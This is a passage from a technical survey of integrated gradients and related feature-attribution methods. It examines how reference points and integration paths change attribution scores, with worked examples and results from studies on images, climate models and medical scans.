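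Caraker and colleagues also use "complete" in another sense, to describe a ranking that orders all the features without ties. Their own result is that when two features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders, so one fixed ranking can't be faithful to all of those models. This doesn't affect whether the scores within one model sum to f(x) − f(x′).

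### What a user has to give up

| Requirements that conflict | Conditions for the conflict | What a user can give up |
|---|---|---|
| Weak dependence and broad completeness | One φ for all models; a map that varies continuously with w and b | The limit of one score per feature |
| Weak dependence and ordinary completeness | A fixed reference or distribution of references; a region where the output varies | The constant map, the exact sum or the fixed reference |
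| The dummy axiom and scores that sum to f(x) | A model with a constant non-zero output | The sum to f(x), in favour of f(x) − f(x′) |
| The local dummy axiom and ordinary completeness | A flat region at a different height from the reference | Zero scores for features with no local effect, or the exact sum |
| Strong symmetry, ordinary completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom | A symmetric model; an input with unequal values | Equal scores for unequal values |
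| Complete, linear scores and reliable inference about local behaviour | A rich class of models; a reference away from the input | The inference from the scores, or the complete and linear method |

An explanation that gives up completeness isn't necessarily weakly dependent. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and the dummy axiom but keep linearity. In one version of their framework, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their full ranges. For 3·x1 + x2 with both features between 0 and 1, the scores are 3·x1 + 0.5 and x2 + 1.5. These scores change with the input even though the model has only one region, and they sum to 2 more than the output.

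A user may not need attribution scores to answer questions about local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the task is clear, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, one extra evaluation at (2.1, 1) is enough to distinguish f from h, since f gives 6.3 and h gives 5.7.

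## How much can the reference point change an explanation?

The reference point sets the total that IG divides among the features. It also affects the division in two ways, by changing each feature's displacement and by changing which linear regions the line to the input crosses. The table shows both effects on the division for the running function at (1.5, 0.9), where the output is 4.4.

| Reference | Output at the reference | Displacement | Average gradient | IG scores |
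|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 0.9) | (1.33, 2.67) | (2.0, 2.4) |
| (0, 0.9) | 2.7 | (1.5, 0) | (1.13, 2.87) | (1.7, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (1.5, −0.1) | (1.125, 2.875) | (1.6875, −0.2875) |
| (0, −1) | −2 | (1.5, 1.9) | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.9) |

Moving the reference from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes x2 from the more important feature to one with a small negative score. Almost all the change comes from the displacement, because x2 is 0.9 above its old reference value and 0.1 below its new one. The average gradient with respect to x2 rises only from 2.67 to 2.875, which by itself would move the score from 2.4 to about 2.6. The negative sign is correct for this comparison because x2 raises the output and is slightly lower in the input than in the reference.

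The displacement of x1 is 1.5 in every row, so its scores, which range from 1.69 to 4.5, differ only because of the path. The score is highest from (0, −1), where the whole line lies in the region with a slope of 3 in x1, and lowest from (0, 1), where 15/16 of the line lies in the region with a slope of 1.

Both effects can be large in trained networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compared the plain gradients of its Lorenz-63 network with methods that in effect multiply the gradient by the input, which is the displacement from an all-zero reference. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35.

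*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 as a photograph fades in from the reference image. The score for the correct class climbed early and then levelled off, so the largest gradients came from images much closer to the reference than to the photograph. A map built from these gradients mostly describes how the network responds to very faint versions of the photograph, and changing the reference would change those images.

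### Features that match the reference

In the second row of the table, x2 equals its reference value and scores 0, although raising x2 raises the output at every point on the line. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts patients' health risks. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with an all-zero reference, IG gives it a score of 0 even if it is the reason the model predicts a high risk. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale likewise score 0 for the label "killer whale". Any other uniform colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

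This blind spot arises because the reference value stands for a missing feature, so a feature with that value ought to score zero. But the same value can also be a real measurement. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. In some patients the sign of disease is the absence of normal pressure waves, which appears in the recording as low values. A zero reference nearly matches those values, so the displacement is smallest in the area a doctor most needs to see.

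Methods that have no reference to set can also miss the effect of zero-valued features. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to using an all-zero reference, so every zero-valued feature gets a score of zero. They add that listing the contributions wᵢxᵢ in a linear model also assumes a reference of zero.

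### Shifting the data without changing the outputs

What a zero means depends on how someone has encoded the data. Suppose a programmer stores x2 − 1 instead of x2 and adjusts the running function to match. With z1 and z2 for the stored values, it becomes

g(z1, z2) = z1 + 3·(z2 + 1) + 2·ReLU(z1 − z2 − 1.5).

The input (1.5, 0.9) is now stored as (1.5, −0.1), and the output is still 4.4. But IG from the reference (0, 0) gives (1.6875, −0.2875) instead of (2.0, 2.4). These are the scores in the third row of the table, because a stored 0 now stands for x2 = 1.

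In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Integrated gradients (IG) with an all-zero reference image gave different maps for the two networks, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps were identical when the reference image was filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second.

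They then made this second reference fail too, by adding a checkered pattern to every image instead of shifting every pixel equally, and again cancelling the change in the biases. The lowest pixel value still defines a uniform image, so the pattern entered the displacement and appeared in the map. In another version, they calculated the pattern so that the gradient times the shifted input would form a cat for one chosen digit, and they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. With both references, IG produced a visible cat as the explanation of a digit. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

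A simple reply is that the reference must be re-encoded along with the data. For any shift m, the line from x′ + m to x + m has the same displacement as the line from x′ to x, and the adjusted network has the same gradients at matching points, so the scores are identical. This holds whether m is uniform, a checkered pattern or an image of a cat. In the example above, starting from (0, −1), which is the old reference in the new encoding, gives (2.0, 2.4) again. The experiments therefore show that rules such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest pixel value" can pick out different references in different encodings, not that IG itself responds to the encoding.

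Kindermans and colleagues partly concede this, writing that normalising the data to undo the shift would restore the invariance of many of the methods, but they consider it a case-by-case remedy. The reply also depends on the user knowing the encoding, which ordinary preprocessing can make easy to forget. If a developer subtracts the average training image from every input, an all-zero reference stands for the average image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that when a climate model's inputs are standardised, zero means the long-term average. Someone who leaves a zero default in place has then chosen a reference without noticing. A cat in a heatmap would reveal the mistake, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar artefact in an explanation of audio or text might not.

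### What the usual references compare

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a single-colour reference by eye on ImageNet photographs. Their maximum-distance image moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, which removes the blind spot. However, the result is close to a negative of the original and contains so much information about it that it can hardly represent the absence of information. A blurred copy represents missing detail better, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel gets little credit. The other two alternatives were random noise, one spread evenly over the range of pixel values and one centred on the photograph. Noise matches some pixels by chance, but averaging over many noise images, as expected gradients do, reduces that problem.

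More recent proposals start from the comparison the user wants to make. The table lists the main choices.

| Reference | Question that the scores address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black or all-zero input | Why this output and not the output for a black image? | Features with the value zero get no credit |
| Mean input | Why not the output for the average case? | The average case may not exist, and its output may not be average |
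| Blurred copy | Why not the output for the same image without fine detail? | Smooth areas get little credit |
| Random noise | Why not the output for meaningless pixels? | Some pixels match by chance, and the model never met such images in training |
| Counterfactual | Why not the output for the same patient without the disease? | Someone has to generate the healthy image |
| Neutral prediction | Why not the output the model would give without any information on the case? | Many inputs have that output |

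*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) defines the neutral prediction as the average outcome for a model that predicts a number, and as the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. The average input may not produce this prediction. In Hentschel's example, the model is (x1 − 1)² + x2, and both features vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1. IG from the mean input would therefore divide up the wrong total, which is the prediction's difference from 1 instead of its difference from 2.

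Choosing a neutral output fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. If the running function's neutral output were 3, both (0, 1) and (4/3, 0) would qualify as references. For the input (1.5, 0.9), the first gives scores of (1.6875, −0.2875) and the second gives (0.5, 0.9). Both sum to 1.4, yet they rank the features in opposite orders. Hentschel proposes averaging the IG scores over training examples whose predictions are close to the neutral value, with the most weight on the closest. If an auditor needs a single reference, Hentschel suggests the neutral input nearest to the average input, but warns that it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

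### One climate prediction, four explanations

Mamalakis and colleagues show how much an explanation can change even when every reference but one has a clear meaning. They trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. It takes a map of one year's temperatures and predicts the global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations, which removes most natural fluctuations. For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C, and they explained that prediction four times.

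The first reference was an all-zero map, for which the network predicts almost 0 °C. Most of the 15.4 degrees was attributed to the area between 55° south and 55° north. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the reference, the scores accounted for only 1.3 degrees of warming and were highest over land and the mid-latitude oceans. The Himalayas stood out only in this map, and many tropical areas only in the first. The network predicted that 2025 was 0.3 degrees warmer than 2022, and with 2022 as the reference, this difference was attributed mainly to the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean. When the reference was the average for 2070–2100, which was 2.6 degrees warmer, most of the globe received negative scores.

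These maps depend on more than displacement. The high latitudes had warmed strongly since 1850–1880, yet they scored close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the network gives them little weight because temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. Similarly, the simulated Pacific had a strong El Niño pattern in 2025, but the map for that comparison did not highlight it, apparently because the network had learned to disregard such natural swings.

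A scientist might reasonably want to know both what distinguishes 2022 from the nineteenth century and what distinguishes it from the end of the twenty-first, so it would be odd to call these maps contradictory. The exception is the all-zero map, which resembles no year on Earth. Its meaning also depends on the unit, because in kelvins it would represent absolute zero.

This example is favourable, however, because the network had only thirteen hidden units and Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as "semi-linear". In a nearly linear model, the gradient changes little along the line, so the reference acts mainly through the displacement and the user can see what has changed. Mamalakis and colleagues also found that IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when both used the same reference. Such close agreement would be less likely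 in a network with many sharply different regions.

Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that classifiers need only one reference because the classes already provide a contrast. They add that the choice of reference is important, and results from medical imaging show how much it matters.

### Healthy copies as references

Geiger and colleagues want a reference in which the classifier detects almost no evidence of the disease, and which is also a plausible medical image and close to the patient's own. A healthy version of the patient's image would meet all three criteria. They generated these healthy versions, called counterfactuals, in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress the image into a short code, then adjusts the code until the classifier labels the decoded image healthy. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while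 steering towards the healthy class, without using the classifier.

For each reference, they measured how much of the attribution fell outside the area that annotators had marked as diseased. Lower is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
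| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Counterfactual (VAE) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The counterfactuals generally do best, although a blurred copy is competitive on chest X-rays. More than half of the attribution still falls outside the marked area in every case. On the brain scans, replacing a black reference with a white one raises that share from 65% to 84%. The manometry results also complicate the blind spot explanation. If values matching the reference were the main problem, a reference of all ones should have done better than all zeros, because it is far from the low pressure values that signal disease, but it did slightly worse.

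Part of the advantage of counterfactuals follows from how IG is defined. Geiger and colleagues prove that with a perfect counterfactual, IG gives no credit to any pixel outside the diseased area, because the two images are identical there and the displacement is zero. This is the same blind spot as before, and IG would give those pixels no credit even if the classifier relied on them. If an X-ray classifier had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the image, and the healthy copy kept the label, IG would give the label a score of zero.

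In practice, the generated counterfactuals differ from the original images in many places. When the map is displacement alone, the difference between an image and its counterfactual, 87% to 97% of the total attribution falls outside the marked area. IG from the same counterfactuals does better on all three datasets, so the gradients add useful information.

Geiger and colleagues have shown that counterfactual references bring the maps closer to the annotators' markings, but it is less clear that the maps also come closer to what the classifier uses. They took the map from the all-zero reference, erased every score outside the area the annotators marked, and then replaced pixels in the order of the remaining scores. If the classifier relied on that area, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the datasets. They suggest that the classifier may use information from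 elsewhere in the image, or that the altered images may be so unnatural that the test means little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Averages are steadier than single explanations

Some recent studies report much smaller effects. Hentschel trained a network on small images of handwritten digits and averaged the importance of each pixel over 540 test images. The averages from the mean image and from the neutral reference correlated at 0.99. A black image was the outlier, and its averages correlated with those from the neutral reference at about 0.75. In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the rankings from all the realistic references correlated at about 0.995.

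The agreement is weaker for individual cases. The mean image and the neutral reference gave the same most important pixel in only 59% of the digit images. Black and neutral references typically shared two or three of the top five pixels. For house prices, the most important feature changed in 17% to 20% of cases, depending on which reference Hentschel compared with the neutral one. Hentschel concludes that sensitivity to the reference is often modest when the references are reasonable. That is fair for someone who wants to know which features the model uses overall, but it may not satisfy a homeowner who asks what drove the estimate for one house, since changing the reference changes the answer in roughly one case in five or six.

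The same caution applies to a reassuring result from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained networks to recognise major depression in recordings from 140 people, half of them patients, with an average accuracy of 91%. They ranked the 19 EEG channels by IG score under two references, and the rankings agreed closely in every round of cross-validation.

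However, they averaged the scores over time, recordings and people before ranking the channels, and Hentschel's results suggest that such averages would be stable. It is also unclear which references they compared. They list an all-zero signal and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data in their methods section, but an all-zero signal and "subject-specific local baselines" in their results section. If they did use the noise, the test was mild, because they had standardised the recordings and so both references centre on the same value.

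Another of Šarčević and Frid's findings may reflect the reference more than they suggest. Deep SHAP ranked the channels quite differently from the other methods, with Kendall's τ between 0.36 and 0.44 (τ measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical). Yet in the climate network, Deep SHAP and IG had given nearly the same explanations. Šarčević and Frid used 40 random training samples as the reference for Deep SHAP and other references for IG, so they changed the method and the reference together. Mamalakis and colleagues had warned against this, because a difference between references can then be mistaken for a disagreement between methods.

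### Arbitrary setting or legitimate comparison?

Kindermans and colleagues call the reference a hyperparameter, a setting that the method leaves to the user. They argue that users who can't tell what follows from their choice can't say much about how reliable the explanation is. The worry is reasonable, because the score of x2 in the first table of this section ranges from −0.29 to 2.4, and anyone who wanted a particular answer could keep trying references until one produced it.

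Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that every explanation needs a reference, just as a car's speed has meaning only relative to an object treated as stationary. In their view, users may choose any reference, provided they read the scores as explaining a difference in outputs by a difference in inputs. They therefore reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to look for a reference with an output near zero. Their example is DETR, a model that finds objects in images and returns class scores and box coordinates for each one. It still returns boxes and scores for a black image, and finding an input that sets all these outputs to zero is practically impossible.

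Defenders of references disagree about how to choose them. Hentschel uses the output to decide which references qualify, whereas Cui and Fan use only the input. To explain an image as such, Cui and Fan recommend the all-zero image because, they argue, zero is the natural origin of pixel values for both people and models. The MNIST experiments count against this argument, since zero is black in one encoding and white in another.

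Their test of quality can't help with the choice of reference either. It measures the gap between the sum of an explanation's scores and the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference. A small gap shows that the software has approximated the integral accurately, but completeness means that the exact integral leaves no gap for any reference. All four rows in the first table pass the test perfectly.

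A reference is easiest to defend as a legitimate comparison when the user can name it before seeing the map and has a reason to care about it. The climate of 1850–1880 meets both conditions, as does a healthy version of a patient's scan. Hentschel's example of a rejected loan application does too, since the natural comparison is with applications that the lender accepted. But few people want to know why a classifier responded differently to a photograph than to a blurred copy or a field of noise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends choosing the reference based on the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to report it. Reporting the reference would at least make it harder to search for a convenient one unnoticed.

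The choice of reference point determines only the endpoints of the path. The route between them also affects how the attribution is split among the features, and even a well-chosen reference does not make IG's scores consistent within a linear region.

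## Does averaging over references or changing the path solve the problem?

If no single reference is clearly right, a natural remedy is to use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages the IG scores from many references. The references come from a distribution D, usually the training data, and feature i gets the score

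EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))].

Here E stands for the average over references x′ from D and over positions α spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Software can estimate this average by sampling. For each draw, it picks one training example as the reference and one position α on the line from that reference to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that position by the input minus the reference. It repeats this and averages the results. Suppose that (0, 0) is the only reference for the running function and the input is (1.5, 0.9). If α is below 5/6, the gradient is (1, 3) and the draw yields (1.5, 2.7). Otherwise the gradient is (3, 1) and the draw yields (4.5, 0.9). The first result is five times as likely as the second, so the average is (2.0, 2.4), which equals the IG scores.

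Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training, where a penalty on the scores can, for example, push neighbouring pixels towards similar importance. One draw per training example at each step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. A single explanation needs far more draws. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients miss their required sum by more than IG misses its own. For expected gradients, that sum is f(x) − E f(x′), the output minus the average output over the references.

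### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces the blind spot for features that match the reference, because a pixel rarely matches all of the references. In a linear model, though, the average score is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of x′ᵢ, which is the score IG would give using the mean reference alone. A feature at its average value still scores 0, because the scores from lower references cancel those from higher ones. In a nonlinear model, the gradients differ from path to path, so the cancellation is usually incomplete.

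*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also asks whether replacing a reference with a distribution merely postpones the choice. It does for the running function. Let a share p of the references sit at (0, 0) and the rest at (1, 0). The line from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.9) stays in the region with gradient (3, 1) and gives the scores (1.5, 0.9), so the average over all references is (1.5 + 0.5p, 0.9 + 1.5p). If p exceeds 0.6, x2 ranks first. At (2, 1), which is in the same region, the average is (3 + p, 1 + p), so x1 ranks first for every p. Each line still crosses the regions between its reference and the input, and the average weights the resulting scores by D.

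There is little evidence that expected gradients improve on IG in general. Erion and colleagues used synthetic data to compare the two on 18 measures of whether the scores find the features a model relies on. Expected gradients did better on 17, which would be very unlikely by chance if the measures were independent. But all 18 measures keep or remove features in different ways in the same dataset, and the margins were small (3.73 against 3.67 on the first). Critics have also objected to the choice of references. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant features, and Anh (2025) reports that it treats all references as equally good. Some later methods therefore use only references whose outputs are similar to the input's.

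### References along the line

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw references from a much smaller set, the points on the line from x′ to x. Let b_s = x′ + s(x − x′), so that s = 0 is the original reference and s = 1 is the input. The displacement from b_s to the input is (1 − s)(x − x′), and IG from b_s is

IGᵢ(x; b_s) = (1 − s)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b_s + u(x − b_s)) du.

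The point b_s + u(x − b_s) lies on the original line at position α = s + u(1 − s). Changing the variable from u to α cancels the factor 1 − s and leaves

IGᵢ(x; b_s) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ₛ¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In other words, moving the reference up the line cuts off the beginning of the integral and changes nothing else. Now draw s at random and average. The gradient at position α counts for every reference at or before α and for none after it. Its weight is therefore G(α), the probability that s is at most α:

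PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ G(α) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

If s is uniform between 0 and 1, then G(α) = α, so the weights rise linearly from 0 at the original reference to 1 at the input. Sampling is unnecessary because the software can compute the same gradients as for IG and weight them.

Averaging over references does not preserve ordinary completeness. IG attributions from b_s sum to f(x) − f(b_s), so their average sums to f(x) − E f(b_s). This differs from f(x) − f(x′) by E f(b_s) − f(x′), the average output along the line minus the output at the reference.

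On the running function at (1.5, 0.9), with (0, 0) as the original reference, the line crosses the crease at α = 5/6. With uniform sampling, the total weight is 25/72 before the crease and 11/72 after it. The weighted gradient is (58/72, 86/72), and multiplying it by the displacement gives scores of about (1.21, 1.08). At (2, 1), the line crosses the crease halfway, and the scores are (2.50, 0.75). Unlike with IG, x1 now ranks first at both inputs. But x1 scores 1.1 times as much as x2 at the first input and 3.3 times as much at the second, although both inputs lie in a region with the same weights. The scores add up to 2.28 and 3.25, while the outputs rise by 4.4 and 6.

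Uniform sampling can also rank the features in the wrong order. Just past the crease, at (1.55, 1), the scores are (1.04, 1.33), so x2 still ranks first. With x2 fixed at 1, the crease is at x1 = 1.5, but x2 keeps the higher score until x1 reaches about 1.59. Under IG it does so until 1.67, so uniform sampling roughly halves the range of misranked inputs.

Placing references closer to the input shrinks the band further and moves the method from IG towards the local gradient. Putting all the references at s = 0 gives every gradient a weight of 1, which is IG. Concentrating them near s = 1 leaves only the gradients close to the input. This also shrinks all the scores, so the table shows them divided by the average weight to make the rows comparable.

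| Weight at position α | Scores at (1.5, 0.9) | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (IG) | (2.00, 2.40) | (4.00, 2.00) |
| α (uniform sampling) | (2.42, 2.15) | (5.00, 1.50) |
| α⁴ | (3.29, 1.62) | (5.88, 1.06) |
| α⁹ | (4.02, 1.19) | (6.00, 1.00) |
| Limit (gradient × displacement) | (4.50, 0.90) | (6.00, 1.00) |

In the last row, the other region no longer contributes, and the remaining difference between the two inputs comes from their displacements from (0, 0).

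Kamalov and colleagues present the method as a remedy for IG's sensitivity to the reference, but none of their experiments changes x′, which still fixes the line. They also claim that uniform sampling makes the scores less noisy. When they added random noise to the gradients of three small functions, the variance of the scores fell to about a third, as their theorem predicts. However, the weights that reduce the variance also shrink the scores. For x1 + x2 + x3, every score falls to 50% of its IG value but the standard deviation falls only to 58%, so the noise relative to the score is about 15% larger than with IG.

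### What another path can change

Other methods keep the reference but replace the straight path with a different one. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) traced some of the noise in IG maps to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight path. Guided IG tries to avoid these gradients by changing the features with the smallest gradients first.

Changing the path between two fixed endpoints can only move credit from some features to others. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes any path as a straight line plus a deviation from it. The total attribution is the same on every path between the endpoints, so the changes that the deviation causes must sum to zero.

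All paths that stay inside a single linear region give the same scores. The gradient is w everywhere in the region, so feature i's score is wᵢ times its displacement. The path also makes no difference, even across regions, if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, because the slope for a feature then doesn't depend on when the others change. The path matters only where features interact, as x1 and x2 do inside the ReLU of the running function. For example, if the function is x1·x2 and the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives scores of (1/2, 1/2), but raising x1 first gives (0, 1).

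Since the totals at (1.5, 0.9) and (2, 1) still differ, no path can restore weak dependence while x′ stays fixed. A path can make the order of the features agree at the two inputs. Raising x1 first ranks x1 higher at both, with scores of (3.5, 0.9) and (5, 1). But that ranking partly reflects the choice to raise x1 first. Raising x2 first gives scores of (1.7, 2.7) and (3, 3).

Some paths also avoid the blind spot. If every feature moves steadily from its reference value to its final value, a feature whose two values match never moves and scores 0. Kavak and Wachinger point out that paths without this restriction can move such a feature away and back, and so give it credit. That credit may not be meaningful, though. From (0, 0.9) to (1.5, 0.9), IG gives x2 a score of 0. Lowering x2 to 0, raising x1 and then returning x2 to 0.9 gives scores of (3.5, −1.8). The sum is still 1.7, but the negative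 score for x2 comes entirely from the detour.

### A path from coarse to fine

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that a better path also makes the choice of reference less important. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between the image and the reference as a sum of simple patterns. Their path adds the strongest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture.

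To measure sensitivity to the reference, they explained a ResNet-18 classifier's predictions for 500 ImageNet photographs using three different references. They evaluated the resulting attribution maps with insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of attribution score and record how the model's output changes. The figures below are the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

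| Method | Zero reference | Mean reference | Blurred reference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The spectral path varies far less than IG, but nearly all of IG's variation comes from the zero reference. Between the mean and blurred references, IG's result changes by only 0.032, which equals the spectral path's entire range. The spectral path's advantage over IG also shrinks, from 0.189 with the zero reference to 0.010 with the blurred one. This is possibly because, from a black reference, the spectral path can move a black pixel away from black and back, since the patterns that cancel out at that pixel are added at different points along the path. If so, the spectral path mainly fixes the blind spot, which a better reference also fixes.

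The table compares test results and not the maps themselves. Two quite different maps can do equally well on such a test.

The path also adds a setting that controls how much successive patterns overlap as they arrive. On photographs of pets, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the result for ResNet-18 from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below ordinary IG's 0.379. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument justifies the order of the patterns but not the faithfulness of the scores.

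### Paths from image generators

Another group of methods takes both the reference and the path from a generative model, which turns random noise into realistic images step by step. Running the model backwards from a photograph recovers a noise image that can serve as the reference. The images in between form a curved path, supposedly more natural than a photograph fading in from black. Because these methods change both the reference and the path, it is hard to tell which change helps.

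Kavak and Wachinger separated the effects of the path and the reference using three image collections, two classifiers and two generative models (a diffusion model and PixelDiT, which uses flow matching). First they straightened the paths but kept the endpoints. For the diffusion model, the straight line did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25. Next they shuffled the noise images, so that each photograph received a reference recovered from another photograph. This helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in 7, although it should have hurt if the pairing carried useful information.

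They then discarded the generator and used fresh random noise. The table gives average results for the main methods.

| Reference | Path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Training images | Straight | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Noise recovered by diffusion | Curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Noise recovered by PixelDiT | Curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
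| One random noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One random noise image | 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 random noise images | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

With the same amount of computation, averaging over 16 references did better than averaging over 16 paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the generators had mostly been supplying noise that could be obtained with less computation.

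The comparison between black and noise references calls for some caution because the test favours references centred near the average colour. It removes pixels by setting them to that colour. In a linear model, doing this to pixel i lowers the output by wᵢ times the pixel's distance from the average colour, which is exactly its IG score from an average-colour reference. The random noise is centred on mid-grey, which is close to the average colour, while black is far from it. This doesn't affect the comparison of straight and curved paths between the same endpoints, or that of 16 references with 16 paths, where both sides use the same kind of noise.

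The theory behind one of these methods leads to a similar conclusion. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose the flow that carries noise to real images with the least total movement, measured by squared speed. In the ideal case, each path is then straight, so the method reduces to IG from a reference paired with the input. When they compared their learned path with a straight line between the same endpoints, the line did slightly better on deletion and the learned path on insertion.

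A learned path can also make explanations less consistent, because they vary with the random seed, which IG from a fixed reference does not. Zhang and colleagues repeated their method with three seeds, and the resulting feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.66. A second round of training, which made the paths more direct, raised the average correlation to 0.88.

### Paths through distributions

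Two recent methods move the path out of input space. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) introduces Reveal-IG, which starts from a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the input being explained. The model's average output over the distribution changes along the way, and Reveal-IG divides that change among the features. For images, each pixel starts as random noise and ends close to its actual value, with a little noise remaining.

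One of their experiments isolates the problem of region crossings. They moved a small bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle, always far from the input they were explaining. The function near the input never changed, but the IG scores shifted sharply whenever the bump crossed the line from the reference to the input. Reveal-IG showed a weaker version of the same effect. Its early distributions are so wide that the bump has little influence on the average, and by the time they narrow, most of their weight is away from the bump.

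Murphy and Shrestha also measured how much explanations change under small shifts in the input, using networks trained on three tabular datasets. Each figure is the largest normalised change in the scores over 50 random shifts, so a lower figure means a more stable explanation.

| Data | Plain gradient | IG | Expected gradients | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 30.1 | 6.4 | 38.4 | 2.5 |
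| California house prices | 80.6 | 13.9 | 28.1 | 6.8 |
| Wine quality | 21.2 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 2.2 |

Averaging over references made the explanations less stable than IG's on all three datasets, although some of that may be sampling noise. The plain gradient satisfies weak dependence but also did badly, probably because many of these movements crossed a border between regions, where the gradient jumps. Reveal-IG smooths out such jumps, so its scores change within a region where the gradient would stay fixed.

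Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as IG on images and close to a thousand times as long on the bicycle data. Its scores sum to a change in average output, which does not end exactly at f(x) because the last distribution still has some spread.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define the reference as an image for which the classifier predicts every class to be equally likely. The method plans a smooth route from the classifier's actual prediction to this undecided one, then changes the image in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow the route. The user doesn't have to choose a reference image, but the steps may stop short of an undecided prediction, in which case the scores account for the difference from the image the method reached. Small changes to the input disturbed these explanations less than IG's on two of six networks and more on the other four. Turning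 a confident prediction into an undecided one usually means leaving the input's linear region, so this path also collects gradients from other regions.

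## Does a reference in the same linear region restore weak dependence?

IG breaks weak dependence partly because its path collects gradients from regions that don't contain the input. A direct remedy is to place the reference inside the input's own linear region, so that the path crosses no other region. Two papers from 2023 claim that this works. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues state in Lemma 1 of *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that a path method satisfies weak dependence if its reference is in the input's region. Akhtar and Jalwana go further in Proposition 2 of *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, claiming that such a reference gives both weak dependence and completeness. Both papers build attribution methods on these claims.

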